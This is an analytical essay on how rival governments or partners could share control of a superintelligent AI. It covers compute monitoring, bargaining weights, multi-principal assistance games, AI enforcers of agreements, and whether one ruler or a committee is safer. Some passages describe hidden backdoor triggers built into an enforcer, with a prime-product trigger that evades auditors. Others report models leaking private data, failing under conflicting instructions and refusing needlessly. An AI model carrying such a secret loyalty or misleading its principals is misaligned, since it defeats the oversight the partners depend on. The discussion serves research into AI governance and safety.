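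### Quarrels that no rule settles

*Is it Actually a Deal?* makes a more basic objection, that the plan describes only half a deal. The plan explains in detail how governments would monitor each other's compute and how they could destroy it, but includes almost nothing on how they would settle a disagreement before resorting to destruction.

The critic's example comes from the scenario, in which a Chinese company gets promising results in continual learning in 2031. Continual learning would let an AI learn on the job from small amounts of data. This could be very valuable, but it would undermine safety tests done before release, because the AI could pick up new abilities afterwards. Chinese regulators think the work is fine, but American regulators want to ban it. The US president calls Xi Jinping, and they bargain, threaten and yell at each other until Xi agrees to a ban that also covers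 American companies. In the scenario, governments would generally ban a practice everywhere if most of them thought it unsafe, with each country's opinion weighted by its bargaining power.

The critic replies that countries sign agreements largely to avoid settling disputes this way. The World Trade Organization's procedure is supposed to produce different results from a contest of strength. The plan has no similar procedure, and the critic asks whether it intends to hold "a regularly scheduled Cuban Missile Crisis" instead. The critic suspects that the procedure is missing because no version would suit both governments. Each would reject a rule that favoured the other, and neither would want to give other countries the deciding vote.

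With only two main partners, the default that applies when they disagree would often decide the result, as it could in MacAskill's plan. If companies may use a new method until both governments agree to ban it, the Chinese company can keep using it, but if they need both governments' approval first, the American regulators can block it.

One of the scenario's authors answered that the team had debated how much structure to impose and still thought its choice was best. The author offered to adopt any better procedure, and argued that open research and the threat to destroy compute would be a significant improvement even without one. The critic still objected that leaders in Beijing and Washington would be trading an uncertain danger from AI for a definite one from their greatest rival, and would want to know the rules first.

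Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that the United States might not destroy any compute in this quarrel over continual learning, and could instead respond with tariffs, extra controls or a refusal to invite China to the next Olympics. Those penalties are far milder than destroying an economy, so a government could move towards superintelligence in steps that were each too small to justify the larger penalty, much as the dictator in Svolik's model takes power from his allies.

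The permission codes could help to fill this gap. A government might switch off one of its rival's data centres for a week, and the rival could do the same in response without ruining anyone. But a mild penalty is also easy to use in trade disputes, and Kokotajlo hopes to prevent that by making the penalty so damaging. A rule about which disputes justified which penalties would reduce that risk, but Plan A doesn't have one.

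### Limiting hardware first

Davidson proposes instead to limit hardware and let software improve slowly. The partners would ban new data centres and chip factories, so a government that broke the deal would have little unused compute to exploit. It would have to build more, which takes time and is hard to hide. Cheating would therefore bring a smaller advantage, and the deal would depend less on anyone's willingness to destroy an economy.

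The main drawback is that new software may be riskier than more hardware. Developers with plenty of compute can run large AIs that reason in words people can read, but if compute is scarce, they are more likely to turn to efficient designs whose reasoning people can't follow. Software also leaks to secret projects more easily than chips do. Davidson would respond with better security and favour methods that work only with large amounts of compute or on particular chips.

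Kokotajlo calls this a very reasonable alternative and says he would be happy with it, but he gives several reasons for preferring the original. One is that governments can destroy a data centre but can't easily make people forget an algorithm. Another is that a safe design may need more compute than a dangerous one. If it needs ten times as much, Plan A's growth could supply the extra compute in a year or two, while under a hardware ban the same work would go ten times more slowly.

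Neither of them claims to know which version is safer. Davidson's best argument is that limiting hardware first is easier to reverse. The partners can start building data centres later if the new software proves too risky. If they build first and then discover that nobody can reliably destroy the data centres in a crisis, they will have to give up some of the most valuable property in the world. This is a good reason to limit hardware at the start, at least until they have tested the monitoring and the permission codes.

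### What China gains and the United States gives up

Plan A would bring China much closer to the United States in compute, and also in software, because China could read every published algorithm. Davidson fears that if the deal then broke down and nobody destroyed any compute, China might win the race, which he thinks would probably lead to a single global dictator. He doesn't consider this decisive, because he expects the plan to reduce the danger from AI itself by more than it increases this risk. The plan would also make the United States the declining partner in Powell's sense, with a reason to break the deal before its lead shrinks. Kokotajlo replies that the United States would keep more compute than China throughout.

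*How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib, 2026) argued in October that China will not accept an agreement that leaves it permanently in second place, and that the United States must be ready to threaten trade restrictions to get a mutual one. Under Plan A, China's main incentive is fear of losing the race. *Is it Actually a Deal?* is less sure that China will feel this fear, because China is only about eight months behind in AI and leads in batteries, robots, electricity and much else. One of the scenario's authors conceded that China would have less reason to want a deal if it caught up, but added that the United States would then have more.

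In September, before a meeting between Trump and Xi, the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) reported that fears of catastrophe had put AI at the top of their agenda. Kokotajlo now wishes the scenario had shown the United States regulating its own companies first and then asking China to do the same. He thinks that China would take the request more seriously if the United States had already accepted some of the burden, and that some protection would be in place if the talks failed. His team estimates a 5 to 20 per cent chance that governments adopt Plan A or something like it.

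## Building the bargain into the AI: weighted goals and automatic enforcement

Plan A relies on governments to punish a breach, and a government may hold back if the punishment would ruin its own economy. Partners who share one AI could instead write their bargain into its goals and leave the AI to carry it out. They would first need a way to combine their different wishes into a single goal.

The standard method comes from the economist John Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*. It uses utilities, which are numbers for how much someone values each outcome, on a scale where a gamble is worth the average of its possible results. A joint policy is efficient, or Pareto-optimal, if no other policy would make one partner better off without making another worse off. Harsanyi's theorem is that if the partners hold the same beliefs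 about what each policy would lead to, an efficient policy maximises a fixed weighted sum of their utilities:

*w*₁*U*₁ + *w*₂*U*₂

Here *U*₁ and *U*₂ are the two partners' utilities. The weights *w*₁ and *w*₂ add up to 1 and stay the same whatever happens.

*Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) gives an example in which Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each values a whole cake at 30, half a cake at 20 and no cake at 0. With equal weights, an even split scores 20 and giving the whole cake to either of them scores 15, so the robot splits it. It would give Alice the whole cake only if her weight were above two-thirds.

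Harsanyi wanted his theorem to give utilitarianism a new foundation, but Amartya Sen later objected that it was hardly relevant to social ethics (Fleurbaey and Mongin 2018). That dispute matters less to partners who share an AI, because they want a deal that wastes nothing and don't have to prove that it is just. But the theorem doesn't tell them what the weights should be, so they have to bargain over those, and each can still compare the result with what it might get by force.

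### When the partners expect different things

Fixed weights can rule out a deal that both partners prefer when they disagree about the future. In Critch and Russell's example, Alice is 90 per cent sure that the cake will turn out to be red, and Bob is 90 per cent sure that it will be green. Each values a whole cake at 30 and half a cake at 20, whatever its colour. If the robot will give the whole cake to Alice if it is red and to Bob if it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, which is more than the 20 from an even split. No robot with fixed weights can give both of them an expected 27, because it would treat a red cake and a green one alike.

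Critch and Russell proved that an efficient AI has to judge each action's value to a partner by that partner's own beliefs. It also has to multiply each partner's starting weight by the probability that partner gave to what the AI has since observed. For example, Alice and Bob start with equal weights, but Alice gave a red cake a probability of 0.9 and Bob gave it 0.1. If the cake is red, Alice's weight becomes 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and Bob's becomes 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. Alice gets the whole cake because she now has nine-tenths of the total weight, which is more than the two-thirds required.

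Small disagreements can have the same effect over time. Suppose partner A thinks each year has a 60 per cent chance of bringing a major scientific advance, and partner B thinks 40 per cent. If seven of the next ten years bring one, A's weight will be about five times B's. A partner who gave no chance to something that then happens permanently loses all its weight.

The gain from such a bet is partly an illusion. Alice and Bob expect a combined 54, but whatever the colour, one gets 30 and the other gets nothing. An even split would have given them a combined 40. The bet is efficient only in the sense that both prefer it beforehand.

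It could still make the difference between sharing an AI and fighting over one. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017), an earlier version of the work, starts with two nations deciding whether to share an extremely powerful AI or build competing ones. If they can't agree on a policy, or bargaining is too complicated, they will probably build separate systems, and an arms race would leave each less time to make its own safe. If each nation valued building its own system at 22 on the scale of the cake example, both would reject an even split but accept the bet.

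### Why the loser would want to reopen the deal

Critch and Russell note that the arrangement works only if the partners are still willing to uphold it after the AI has settled their bets. They don't model what the loser might do, but we can infer it by adding a possible fight to their example. Suppose Bob would have an even chance of winning the whole cake in a fight that costs each of them 5. The fight is worth 0.5 × 30 − 5 = 10 to him. Before anyone sees the cake, he expects 27 from the bet and has no reason to fight. Once he sees that the cake is red, he expects nothing from the bet and would rather fight. If both foresee this, the bet is worth only 10 to each, and they should choose the even split, which neither would fight over.

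A smaller bet could hold without an enforcer if it left the loser with at least as much as a fight would. So could a bet on who would win a fight. In the earlier example, two partners each put their own chance of winning at 65 per cent and expected 55 out of 100 from a fight, so no split could satisfy both. Suppose an AI could test who would win and give that partner everything. Each would expect 65 from the bet, more than from a fight, and the loser would have no reason to fight because it would know from the test that it would lose. But the AI would have to see both sides' secret plans, and each side would have to trust it not to pass them on.

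Critch and Russell make several other assumptions that partners might not meet. The partners must know exactly what policy they have chosen and what each of them believes, and must have stopped changing their minds in response to one another. Any disagreement that remains under these conditions can't come from private information, so it must have another cause, such as different starting assumptions. The model also leaves out anything the partners do after the AI starts work, which Critch and Russell say needs separate treatment. This omission matters because a partner could tamper with what the AI observes, as Alice could by dyeing the cake red.

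### What partners would tell a shared AI

An AI that weighs its partners' wishes also has to learn what they are, and a partner may gain by lying. Suppose that A and B have equal weights, and the AI can spend the next year on medicine, energy or defence. A values these at 10, 6 and 0, while B values them at 1, 6 and 10. If both are honest, the AI works on energy, which has the highest total, at 12. But if A claims that energy is worth only 3 to it, the totals become 11, 9 and 10, and the AI works on medicine. A then gets 10 instead of 6, and B gets 1 instead of 6.

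Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, showed that this problem is hard to avoid. They studied a robot that watches several people act, infers what they want and then acts for all of them. They used a theorem by Allan Gibbard to examine rules that give each person a best strategy whatever the others do. If people care far more about the robot's later actions than about their own demonstrations, and the robot doesn't choose at random, such a rule must either let one person decide or allow only two outcomes. Choosing the decider by lot would also give everyone such a strategy, but for partners in a superintelligence that would amount to awarding sole control by lottery.

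They also tested a standard learning method in a small simulated world with two people. Demonstrating honestly worked best for the second person when the two had similar tastes, but a misleading demonstration worked better when their tastes clashed.

Economists can sometimes restore honesty by charging people for the loss that their stated wishes impose on others. In the example with A and B, B would get 10 if A had no say, so A would pay 4 if the AI chose energy and 9 if it chose medicine. A would then end up with 6 − 4 = 2 by being honest, but only 10 − 9 = 1 by lying. However, the partners would need to pay with something they valued independently of the AI.

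Another remedy is to make lying directly reduce the liar's own reward. A follow-up paper, *Multi-Principal Assistance Games: Definition and Collegial Mechanisms* (Fickinger, Critch and colleagues, 2020), has people first do some work for their own benefit while the robot watches. If this work earns them a large enough part of their reward, their best strategy is to pursue what they really want, and the robot learns their true preferences. This remedy would probably be weak for a superintelligence, because its owners would get nearly all their reward from the AI's work and very little from their own.

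Today's AI systems also have trouble following a stated order of priority, which is easier than weighing the partners' interests. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, gave 26 models conflicting instructions from several users. In one case, a chief executive tells the AI to halt work on a new model, and an engineer asks it to continue. The leading models often failed to keep their priorities stable when users' aims conflicted, and they revealed more private information as conversations went on. Yang and colleagues attribute these failures to training that treats every instruction as coming from one user. They ran the tests by April 2026, so newer models may do better, but the tests covered only rules fixed in advance.

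Making an AI more guarded can also make it less useful. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026) covers AIs that represent one person in dealings with others who push back. The methods it tested reduced betrayals of that person's interests, but they also led to more unnecessary refusals. In a jointly owned AI, such refusals would look much like deadlock.

### An institution run by AIs

Even an AI with perfectly chosen weights would not help for long if its goals drifted or somebody could overpower it. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, argues that neither has to happen. It claims that an institution run by AIs with human-level abilities could pursue almost any set of goals for millions of years, and plausibly trillions, but it says little about how likely anyone is to do this.

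They begin with how to store the agreement. Later readers of a written constitution have to guess what its authors would have thought about new cases, but a whole AI mind that understood the agreement could be stored and could answer questions about it. Keeping several copies would protect the data from errors and, if the copies were in different places, from local disasters. If each of three copies has an independent 1 per cent chance of being wrong about some item, the majority will be wrong roughly 0.03 per cent of the time. With five copies, the figure falls to roughly 0.001 per cent.

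The institution's staff would also be AIs. Human officials want status, safety and money as well as whatever their employer wants, and they can join a coup. AIs could have the institution's goals and few others. Ageing may matter less than these conflicts of interest. Forethought cites an analysis by Anders Sandberg which found that the average dictator would stay in office only about four years longer if nobody aged.

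The AIs might still change as they learned about the world. The institution could limit this by regularly resetting them to a thoroughly tested version, and by having AIs with less exposure to new ideas check the work of those with more. For important decisions, it could start several fresh copies, give each a different summary of the facts, and take a majority vote. Voting can correct random errors, but not a flaw that every copy shares. An institution that feared change enough could also avoid troublesome arguments altogether, or even halt technological progress.

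Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think the arguments about storage and about resisting attack are solid. They are less sure that people can give AIs the intended goals and keep those goals from drifting, though they think an institution could more likely than not eliminate any internal drift. The claim about millions of years also depends on a large majority of the world's economic and military powers agreeing to set up the institution and giving it the means to defend itself. A consortium of great powers might meet those conditions, but a company's board could not, because its government could switch the AI off.

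### How an enforcer would remove the commitment problem

Forethought speculates that parties with different values could design an AI that represents a compromise between them and give it enough power to enforce that compromise. This would address the commitment problem, because a party that grew stronger could not use its strength to change the terms.

In the earlier example, where A was about to grow stronger, fighting at once was worth 0.4 to B and waiting was worth at most 0.19. Suppose A and B have an enforcer that will, with probability *q*, uphold an equal split worth 0.5 to each. If it fails, B is left with 0.19. B should wait if 0.5*q* + 0.19(1 − *q*) is at least 0.4, which requires *q* to be at least about 68 per cent. The enforcer therefore doesn't have to be perfectly reliable, and it has to last only as long as the partners expect to need it.

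An enforcer could also remove the advantage of striking first if it made every unauthorised attack fail, and it could save the partners much of what they spend on guarding against each other. It would enforce their promises, as the computer did in Quek's experiment. Bob would then keep to his bet on the cake too, since he would gain nothing by fighting once he had lost.

If the AI already did most of the partners' work, it could often enforce the bargain by refusing orders that broke it. Refusal is milder than the automated retaliation Davidson suggested for Plan A, but it can't stop a partner who has a second AI elsewhere. Enforcement would then require inspectors, and perhaps weapons.

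Such an AI would follow the agreement even when a partner ordered it not to, unlike the obedient system that shared control usually assumes. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes between a corrigible AI, which accepts correction from legitimate authorities, and a submissive one, which follows anyone's instructions, including malicious ones. It treats designing an AI that is corrigible without being submissive as an unsolved problem. For an AI enforcing the agreement, the legitimate authority would have to be the partners acting together under their own rules, so the AI would have to recognise a forged or coerced vote.

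### Who builds the enforcer and who checks it

Whichever partner trains the enforcer could give it a secret loyalty that auditors may fail to detect. The temptation to do so would be greater than with an ordinary AI, because the other partners would be giving up their own means of defence.

Forethought thinks the partners could make the checking easier by using an AI no cleverer than a person. They would not need to match the abilities of rival systems if the institution could prevent anyone from using them, and they could spend years studying one design. Testers as capable as the AI should be able to spot any flaw in a test that would reveal to the AI that it was being tested. They could also inspect its internal workings directly, and use many copies of a trusted AI to examine every part.

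Testing would still miss some hidden triggers. Multiplying two very large prime numbers is easy, but recovering them from the product can be practically impossible. A partner could choose two such primes, build only their product into the enforcer, and train it to serve whoever supplied the primes. The AI could check the primes instantly, but the other partners' testers couldn't find them. For triggers of this kind, Forethought suggests supervising the AI whenever it receives an unprecedented input, or examining its internal workings to find the trigger. Supervision works only if the supervisors don't share the same hidden loyalty.

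A weaker enforcer is easier to check but may not be able to enforce the bargain. An AI with human-level abilities might not understand what a partner's superintelligence is planning. Forethought accepts that the institution might have to stay at the cutting edge of AI, possibly by prohibiting any AI better than its own. Partners who wanted to use a superintelligence would then need an enforcer of similar ability, and would lose much of the benefit of a simpler design.

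### The period before anyone switches it on

An enforcer can't protect the partners while they are still building it. A partner that would do better by force than under the agreement has until the enforcer is switched on to act, and all the partners know that deadline is approaching.

Suppose that A and B would have even odds in a fight today, that each would lose the equivalent of 0.1 of the prize by fighting, whoever wins, and that nearly all the benefits will come after the enforcer starts. B could expect 0.4 of the prize from fighting now, so the agreement must give B at least that much. A grows stronger while the enforcer is being built. If A's chance of winning has risen to 70 per cent by the last day before the enforcer starts, A could expect 0.6 from seizing control, and a 60–40 split just satisfies both. If it has risen to 75 per cent, A could expect 0.65 and no split satisfies both,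 so B should fight at the start. The agreement can therefore hold through a shift of up to 20 percentage points in the odds, which matches the 0.2 of the prize that the two would lose between them in a fight.

If A's chance of winning rises by ten points a year, the partners therefore have only two years to negotiate the agreement and then build, test and start the enforcer. A government that rushed the testing would make a seizure less likely, but it would also make a hidden trigger more likely to go undetected.

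Forethought points out that an institution doesn't need all its stability at first. It could start with enough to last a few decades and add more as people learned how. Partners could similarly give a simple enforcer a few powers early, such as control over who may copy the weights, and extend its role later. Each extension would need to be small, because a sudden jump in power can cause a fight, and giving the enforcer an army would be a very large jump.

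### Unclear terms and later changes

Suppose the agreement forbids the AI from helping one partner gain an advantage over another, and A asks it to train A's engineers, who will then understand the system better than B's do. Somebody has to decide whether this breaks the rule. A sole owner could decide, but *MPAC* (2026), which proposes rules for AIs that work for different owners, notes that several independent owners have nobody who can.

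Forethought would leave the decision to a stored AI judge. Before signing, the partners could discuss difficult cases with the judge at length, then save it. When a dispute arose, the institution would start fresh copies, present the facts to each in a different order and compare their answers. If the answers depended on the order, that would show that the terms didn't settle the matter, and the institution could choose an option that was acceptable to everyone though best for nobody. The other AIs would only have to check that they were following the judge's interpretation. This would keep parts of the institution from gradually adopting different versions of the agreement.

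If the technology existed, the partners could also store copies of their minds and let the copies decide. But copies of people who disagree would probably disagree too, so this would recreate the committee and its risk of deadlock.

Discussing difficult cases in advance moves the conflict to an earlier date. *AI 2027*'s committee kept the peace partly by postponing such questions. A judge that asks about them one by one would force the members to see where they disagree. Agreement is also harder to reach with more partners. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) argues that the set of preferences a group shares shrinks rapidly as the group grows. If each partner independently finds 80 per cent of possible clauses acceptable, two partners will both accept 64 per cent, ten will all accept about 11 per cent, and twenty will all accept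 about 1 per cent.

Partners also have to decide whether they can change the agreement later. If a majority can amend it, a faction could vote to take the others' shares, and the enforcer would carry this out. Requiring everyone's consent would prevent this. It would also protect the bet on the cake, since Alice would not agree to give Bob half once she had won. But the last partner to consent could demand large concessions before agreeing to fix an obvious mistake, and a faction might threaten the others into consenting.

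An agreement that nobody can amend avoids threats but makes every error permanent. A partner whose weight had fallen to zero after one overconfident prediction would stay powerless as long as the institution lasted. People born later would have no say either. Forethought warns that locking in bad values could be an existential catastrophe. It thinks it is plausibly better to let an institution change only through a few approved means, such as democratic votes or moral reflection. Partners would then have to agree on what counts as a vote and who may vote, and a partner who expected to lose such votes would want to restrict them from the start.

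### Why a lasting deal is harder to reach

*Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (Fearon 1998) argues that states must first choose one of many possible agreements and then keep it. Many scholars of international cooperation had thought that states would cooperate more easily if they expected to deal with each other for a long time. Fearon argued that a long future makes an agreement easier to keep, because a state that cheats has more to lose, but can make it harder to reach. The terms matter more when they will last, so each side has more reason to hold out for better ones.

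In his model, two states must choose between a deal that favours the first and one that favours the second, and each waits for the other to give way. Suppose a jointly owned AI would produce benefits worth 1 a year, and the partners must choose between a 60–40 split in A's favour and one in B's favour. Each partner loses 0.1 for every year without a deal. A partner that gives way gets 0.4 a year instead of losing 0.1, so waiting another year leaves it 0.5 worse off. If it waits and the other gives way, it gets 0.6 a year, an extra 0.2 for as long as the deal lasts.

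The value of that extra 0.2 depends on how heavily the partners discount the future. At 10 per cent a year, it is worth 0.2 ÷ 0.1 = 2 in total. A partner is then willing to wait if it expects the other to give way at a rate of 0.5 ÷ 2, or 25 per cent, a year. If both give way at that rate, the average wait is two years. At 1 per cent a year, the extra 0.2 is worth 20, each side gives way at a rate of only 2.5 per cent a year, and the average wait is 20 years.

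The partners' discount rate includes the risk that the deal will collapse, so a reliable enforcer lowers it. Fearon concludes more generally that states may find it harder to agree on international rules when they expect those rules to be stronger. An AI that could uphold an agreement for a million years would be an extreme case of this. But the partners' own impatience limits the effect. If a leader discounts the future at 5 per cent a year for other reasons, such as elections or old age, no enforcer can lower the rate below that, and the average wait in this example stays at about four years.

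Even so, the delay could be dangerous. If A's chance of winning a struggle rises by ten percentage points a year, a two-year wait would leave the partners no time to build the enforcer. A would also have a reason to prolong the talks if B had to offer more as A grew stronger. B might see this and attack during the talks.

Fearon's historical evidence fits the argument but doesn't establish it. Governments often settle short-term currency agreements quickly, while Russia and Japan have disputed the Kuril Islands for decades, and territorial agreements normally last. In June 1955 John Foster Dulles, the American secretary of state, wrote that the Soviet economy could not match American military output indefinitely, and that the United States should not give up this bargaining power for little in return. Fearon reads this as a decision to continue a costly arms race to get better terms later.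 He acknowledges that he could not measure states' discount rates well enough for a proper test, and that technical complexity and domestic politics also delay agreements.

His model also allows only two possible deals. If the partners can offer any split and know exactly how much each wants a deal, standard bargaining models predict immediate agreement. If they don't know how much the others want a deal, a long wait is still possible, because a partner can hold out to prove that it can manage without one. Having more partners can speed up agreement, since the others may make a deal without a partner who holds out. That threat is weaker against a partner whose consent the project needs, such as the country with most of the compute.

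An enforcer can still help the partners. Fearon also points out that states which expect nobody to keep an agreement have no reason to negotiate seriously, and may sign something vague. He notes that control of a government can be effectively impossible to divide in a civil war, because the side that gains power can use a single betrayal to cripple its opponents permanently. A reliable enforcer would make control divisible and give the partners a reason to negotiate seriously.

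The partners could reduce the incentive to hold out by making only a few terms permanent, such as a ban on seizure and a minimum share for each partner, and renegotiating the rest every few years. Each round would settle less, so partners would have less reason to delay agreement in order to win better terms. They would still have to agree on the minimum share at the start, and a partner that expected to gain bargaining power later would want it to be low.

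## One controller or several: the 2026 argument over which is safer

Partners who share control of an artificial superintelligence (ASI) may face years of bargaining over an enforcer, and perhaps a struggle before it starts. Herd (2026) argues in *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages* that putting one person in charge might be the least bad practical option. The essay appeared in August, alongside a shorter debate between Seth Herd and the pseudonymous writer cousin_it. The two still disagreed when they published, after exchanging about ten rounds of private drafts over a month.

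### Whether secure power would improve a ruler

Herd thinks that nearly everyone wishes other people more good than harm, and that powerful people are only modestly worse than average. In his view, competition for power has done much to make rulers cruel. Most monarchs and their families risked death or torture if they lost the throne, and their advisers had good reason to flatter them. A ruler with a loyal superintelligence and no rivals would have nothing to fear and could get an honest answer to any question. Herd expects that most people would become better under those conditions over decades or centuries.

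He also blames much of the suffering under dictators on ignorance and greed. In the late 1950s a Soviet regional party chief promised Khrushchev that he would triple meat production, then slaughtered so many animals that he crippled production in later years. King Leopold II of Belgium let his agents brutalise the Congolese because he wanted rubber. A superintelligence could have exposed the meat plan at once, and it could supply a ruler with all the rubber he wanted without forcing anyone to work. Making everyone else rich would cost the ruler almost nothing, so even a slight wish to help people might be enough to make him do it.

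Herd puts the chance of a good or very good outcome at 90 to 99 per cent if one powerful person gains control and keeps it for as long as they like. For the people most likely to get that control, he puts the chance of a truly horrible outcome at 1 to 10 per cent. He stresses how uncertain he is. He found almost no earlier analysis of the question, and he writes that everything he knows about Russian serfdom, one of his main historical examples, came from asking two AI models.

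Experiments give him partial support. Maner and Mead, in *The essential tension between leadership and power*, found in five experiments that leaders mostly served their group's goals, but that those who wanted to dominate others put their own interests first when their position was insecure. No experiment can give someone unlimited power for decades, though, so these results can't show that security improves anyone's character. The person who ends up with sole control of a superintelligence may also be someone who badly wanted to dominate others.

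### A ruler who needs nobody

cousin_it draws the opposite lesson from the same history. Leopold treated Belgians well while his agents were killing Congolese people. Since the ruler was the same, cousin_it concludes that what mattered was how much power he had over each group. He doesn't think people would be safer under a ruler who had no use for their labour, because the early United States had little use for Native Americans and drove them off their land. A ruler with more resources than he could ever use might still prefer to replace humans with creatures more to his taste, or force his religion on everyone.

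According to cousin_it, such a ruler probably wouldn't want honest advice either. He says rulers have always liked yes-men, and points to the American government's demand that Anthropic's AI not restrict it in any way. Herd replies that a superintelligence would flatter its owner only if the owner asked it to, and that the owner would remember asking. This is a weak safeguard, since plenty of powerful people knowingly surround themselves with flatterers.

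A reader of Herd's essay objected that most people would call someone evil if he hurt others whenever it profited him. Herd answered that profit would no longer matter to the owner of a superintelligence. That may be true of material gains such as rubber and land, but abundance doesn't satisfy a desire for revenge or for other people's obedience. Herd accepts that competition for social standing could remain a problem.

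*ai centralization and the one ring* instead argues that people usually behave well because they have broadly similar amounts of power and depend on one another. If that is right, someone with secure sole power would no longer feel the pressure that keeps most people decent. Members of a committee would still feel some of it, at least from their colleagues.

### What Herd concedes about small groups

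The two writers mainly compared a sole ruler with a world in which many people own powerful AIs. Herd fears that world because an AI able to invent weapons or build a better AI is like "a gun that can turn into a nuke." Defenders would have to stop every new kind of weapon, and he thinks this would take surveillance so complete that whoever ran it would hold all the power anyway. cousin_it expects defences to improve along with weapons, so that if someone made a virus in a basement, somebody else's AI could find the cure.

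A committee that shares one AI falls between these two cases, because its members have no systems of their own. Herd writes that a small cooperative group would keep most of the advantages of a sole ruler and would probably be safer, since an exceptionally bad person would be less likely to get full control. He thinks roughly averaging the members' wishes would remove most of the danger of horrible values if the AI left them with nothing to gain from a power struggle. An AI that enforced their bargain might do this.

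Herd favors concentrating power partly because he fears that AIs will pursue goals of their own, which he thinks becomes more likely as more people build them. Without that fear, he says, he would be undecided between concentrating power and spreading it. So if the AI obeys its controllers, he gives little reason to prefer one ruler to a small group that gets along, and his argument against sharing control depends on how likely the group's members are to fight.

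cousin_it has his own worry about rivals at the top. An overlord who spends resources on ordinary people has less to spend on competing with the other overlords, so the winners will tend to be those who care least about everyone else. He had separate AIs in mind, but co-controllers who spend their shares preparing for a struggle would face the same pressure.

### Why a coalition might resist dictatorship

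In the Intelsat-style plan he wrote for Forethought, MacAskill gives two reasons why a coalition of democracies is less likely to turn authoritarian than a single democracy. First, each member fears that the others will disempower it, so each will demand checks and balances. Second, because few democratic leaders want to be dictators, the median leader is much less likely to want to be one than a leader picked at random. If each of five leaders independently had a 20 per cent chance of wanting dictatorship, the chance that at least three did would be about 6 per cent.

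The second reason holds only if the median leader decides. In MacAskill's own plan, the United States has 52 per cent of the votes, so the American president decides ordinary matters and the figure returns to 20 per cent. The protection applies only to major decisions that need other countries' votes.

In an interview summarised in Wiblin (2026), *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think*, MacAskill argued that with "just five countries" it becomes unlikely that all of them end up authoritarian. If each has a 20 per cent risk, the chance that all five become authoritarian is about one in 3,000. But the chance that at least one does is 67 per cent, so the outcome depends heavily on whether the others could contain that country. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) predicts that they could oppose it. MacAskill also thinks that joint control would make each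 country less likely to become authoritarian. When several governments write the AI's rules together, all of them have an interest in forbidding it to help, say, an American president stage a coup at home.

These calculations treat the five countries as independent, although political movements often spread across borders. The choice of partners also matters. *AGI and World Government* cites a survey of 24 countries in which 64 per cent of respondents approved of rule by the military or a strongman, compared with 31 per cent in the countries most likely to join an AGI project.

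Sharing power may also lead to worse decisions. In experiments described in Stanford Social Innovation Review, Cameron Anderson and John Angus Hildreth found that powerful people's egos often got in the way when they had to work together. A committee might therefore run an AI badly even if it is good at stopping a dictator.

### How many people should hold power

Even a well-meaning sole ruler might produce a future much worse than it could have been. MacAskill told 80,000 Hours that any single person probably has the wrong moral views, even after reflection. He also thinks people reflect best when they argue with equals, which a dictator doesn't have.

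Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* estimates that roughly 10,000 to 1 million people should hold power for the best future, if they differ from one another about as much as two people picked at random from the world's population.

The main model has three types of powerholder. "Bodhisattvas" have the correct values and want to use as much of the universe as possible to promote them. "Rivals" also want distant galaxies, but for something incompatible, such as keeping them empty. "Easygoers" care mostly about what happens nearby and leave the distant resources to the others. The value of the future is the bodhisattvas' share of those resources, *B*/(*B* + *R*), where *B* and *R* are the numbers of bodhisattvas and rivals.

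Suppose one person in 10,000 is a bodhisattva and one in 10,000 is a rival. On average, a sole ruler picked at random achieves 0.01 per cent of the possible value, and a committee of twenty achieves about 0.2 per cent. With 10,000 powerholders, the average is about 43 per cent. Adding more powerholders can't raise the average above 50 per cent, because rivals are as common as bodhisattvas.

Small committees do much better if good values are common. If a quarter of people were bodhisattvas and another quarter were rivals, a sole ruler would average 25 per cent and a committee of five about 48 per cent. Forethought's estimate of how common bodhisattvas are ranges from one person in four to one in a million, so we can't tell from the model how much a committee of five would gain.

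A larger number of powerholders could also pay for what Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) calls moral public goods, which are things many people want for moral reasons, such as an end to factory farming. Suppose each powerholder values a dollar spent on such a good a thousandth as much as a dollar spent on themselves, so nobody would pay for it alone. If 2,000 of them agree to pay a dollar each, each gets a benefit they value at two dollars. With fewer than 1,000 people, each would get a benefit worth less to them than the dollar they paid.

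Adding people raises the risk that one of them is a "destroyer", who would ruin everything if he could. If one person in a million is a destroyer, a group of 10,000 has a 1 per cent chance of including one, and a group of a million has a 63 per cent chance. When Forethought adds destroyers to the main model, the best number of people falls to about 10,000. The rate of destroyers is a wild guess, though, and Forethought thinks it fairly unlikely that one person could do so much damage.

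Better reflection is probably the most relevant benefit for a committee of five or twenty. Forethought thinks most of the gain from having equals who disagree comes when the number of powerholders rises from one to somewhere between ten and a hundred. But people who seize power together are likely to know each other and think alike. A group that includes both company insiders and government officials might argue more usefully than a group of only one or the other.

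Members who disagree can also trade, and similar values don't always make this easier. In an example from Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, Annie and Bob are both religious but worship different gods, while Claudia cares about the environment. Annie probably has more to gain from a deal with Claudia, since no single act of worship would satisfy both her and Bob.

Differences in values also make threats possible. If Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, Alice can threaten to mistreat them unless Bob gives her what she wants. Forethought warns that carrying out such threats could destroy most of the future's value, even if it used only a small fraction of all resources. In the 80,000 Hours interview, MacAskill called extortion his biggest worry about distributing power widely.

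### Comparing the risk of a terrible ruler

Suppose that each candidate for power has a 5 per cent chance of being terrible, which is near the middle of Herd's range. The risk from a sole ruler is then 5 per cent. A committee of five has a 23 per cent chance of including at least one terrible member (1 − 0.95⁵), but assume that such a member can prevail only by winning a struggle for sole control. Let *s* be the chance that a struggle happens.

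If all five members are equally likely to win, the winner is terrible 5 per cent of the time, so the committee's risk is 0.05 × *s*. Even if a struggle is certain, sharing is no riskier than picking a sole ruler at the start.

However, ruthless people may be better at winning struggles. Suppose that when a committee has at least one terrible member, a terrible member wins half the time. The risk is then 0.226 × 0.5 × *s*, which exceeds 5 per cent once *s* is above about 44 per cent. If terrible members win four struggles out of five, sharing becomes riskier once *s* is above about 28 per cent.

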